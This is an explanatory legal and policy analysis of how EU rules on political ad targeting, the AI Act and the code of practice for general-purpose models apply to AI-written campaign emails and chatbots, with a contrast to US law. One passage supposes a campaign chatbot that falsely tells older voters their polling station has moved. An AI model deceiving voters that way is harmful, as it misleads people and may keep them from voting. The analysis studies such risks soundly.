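The party needs no consent to show the same text to every reader, but it does need consent if the site's software uses personal data to find the readers most likely to respond. This rule on delivery closes a gap, because in the test of hiking advertisements on Meta, changing only the words changed the share of men in the audience.

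### An email sorted by religion

The Regulation exempts a party's email newsletter to its members from the consent conditions if the messages are based only on data that members provided when they signed up. The exemption ends when the party uses personal data to "further select the recipients and the messages they receive". A party that has a model write one version for Catholics and another for Muslims therefore loses the exemption, even if every member gets an email.

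The party must then meet the ordinary conditions, and religion is sensitive data. A party that infers members' religion from their names and uses it to predict which argument will appeal to them is clearly profiling. If members stated their religion themselves, the party could argue that it is only sorting a list, not evaluating anyone. That argument is weak, because the only reason to sort the list is an assumption about what believers want to hear. If the argument is rejected, the members' consent cannot make the email legal.

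Sorting the same list by age is harder to judge, because age is not sensitive data but party membership reveals a political opinion. A strict regulator could decide that any prediction about party members uses sensitive data, while a lenient one would consider only the attribute that determined the message.

A party that writes and sends the email itself may also omit the label and transparency notice, because those requirements apply to paid advertising services. The targeting rules do cover in-house work, and they include separate duties to keep records and explain the targeting.

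### A chatbot that adapts to the voter

The Regulation fits chatbots least well. A campaign that buys phone numbers from a data broker and has a chatbot message those people online breaks the rule that the data must come from the people themselves. But a voter might open the chatbot on a party's website and say that she rents her home, is worried about her diabetes and usually votes Green. The chatbot then chooses arguments to suit her, based on what she told it.

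The definition of targeting covers techniques that address an advertisement "only to a specific person" on the basis of personal data. Read literally, this includes a reply that a party's chatbot writes for one voter based on what she has just said. The party would need her explicit consent before the chatbot adapted its replies to her at all. Even with consent, it could not use her illness or her usual vote to predict what would persuade her. Under this reading, a chatbot could hardly hold a normal conversation about politics, because people reveal their political opinions when they discuss it.

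On a narrower reading, targeting means deciding who receives a message, so replying to a voter's question would not count because she was not selected using her data. The GDPR would still apply, and it allows the use of sensitive data with explicit consent.

In its discussion paper for the March meeting, the EDPB (2026) asked how companies distinguish "permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling", and participants replied that the boundary was unclear. Regulators have not settled the matter, but the board is preparing guidelines on these rules. A sensible boundary might let a chatbot answer a concern the voter raises but not store it or infer other sensitive facts from it. The rule on minors is simpler. If a user says she is 14, the chatbot may not use her data to target her.

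### What the AI Act adds

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

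Demographic tailoring alone does not meet this test. A pension message for older women may persuade them without impairing their judgment. A chatbot that falsely tells them their polling station has moved comes much closer, because it deceives them and may stop them from voting. It is less certain whether a vote changed by a misleading argument counts as significant harm. Causation would also be hard to prove. In Google DeepMind's experiments, telling a model to manipulate people made no significant difference to their decisions.

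The Act also classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. These systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The category includes campaign chatbots but excludes systems whose output does not directly reach voters, such as software that organizes a campaign's schedule or logistics or plans its canvassing routes.

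AI-written advertisements are harder to classify. Voters read the model's words, which suggests they are directly exposed to its output, but a campaign worker may have chosen and edited those words first. General assistants such as ChatGPT are not intended to influence votes, but a campaign that turns one into a persuasion tool may take on the duties of a provider. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

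These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them by 16 months. It left the existing bans in place, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists two new bans that start on December 2, 2026, but they concern sexual images and do not affect campaigns.

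| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act ban on manipulative techniques | February 2, 2025 |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Limits on targeting political advertisements | October 10, 2025 |
| AI Act duties for systems meant to influence votes | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |

France's presidential election in the spring of 2027 will therefore take place before the high-risk duties apply.

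Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess severe risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Its chapter on safety and security lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior in large populations or among powerful decision-makers. The chapter names personalized targeting as one method. Meta declined to sign the code. OpenAI signed it a few months after removing persuasion from its own list of severe risks, so it still has to assess manipulation for models it offers in the EU.

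The code applies to developers, not campaigns. Its safety and security chapter covers only models above a high threshold, which the Act bases mainly on the computing power used in training. The small open model that the UK researchers made more persuasive would fall far below that threshold.

### The contrast with the United States

An American version of the EU's targeting rules would face a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to the use of data, striking down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their marketing to doctors. A law that barred campaigns from using voters' data to choose a message would have to overcome that precedent, and it would restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

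State laws on AI in campaigns mostly address deepfakes, and even these laws can be struck down. In 2025, a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. Disclosure rules for campaign chatbots, such as California's, regulate less speech and are easier to defend in court. American campaigns can therefore still combine voter files with purchased data and have a model write messages for each group, unless the model's developer forbids it.

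### Whether limits on data fit the evidence

Limiting the use of personal data is a poor way to make political messages less persuasive, if that was the EU's aim, because generic messages did about as well as tailored ones in the Oxford experiment and personalization added little in the UK experiments. A campaign that uses no personal data can still mislead voters, because the Regulation does not restrict the content of advertisements.

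The ban on profiling with sensitive data fits the evidence better than the consent rule for age and sex. Targeting helped most with the pretested immigration videos, where matching by party alone was enough. An EU campaign could not use party support to predict which video would persuade someone, even with consent, because party support reveals a political opinion. Campaigns need explicit consent to use age and sex, although targeting by these traits has shown no comparable benefit in political messages.

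Besides concerns about persuasion, the European Union justifies the Regulation by the risks of fragmented public debate, selective outreach and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The finding that generic messages persuade about as well as tailored ones does little to weaken these other reasons. It also makes the restrictions easier to defend, since a campaign that stops using personal data loses little of its persuasiveness.

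That argument assumes that campaigns can still buy untargeted advertisements, but they cannot do so on Meta or Google. In practice, the Regulation has therefore deprived honest campaigns of a channel for generic messages as well as tailored ones. Liberties' *Joint Civil Society Statement* (December 2024) warned that Google's withdrawal would restrict citizens' access to diverse political debate. Regulators could reduce this loss by stating exactly which advertisements need no personal data, so that platforms could sell them without fear of a fine. Participants at the March meeting asked the board for examples of such advertisements.
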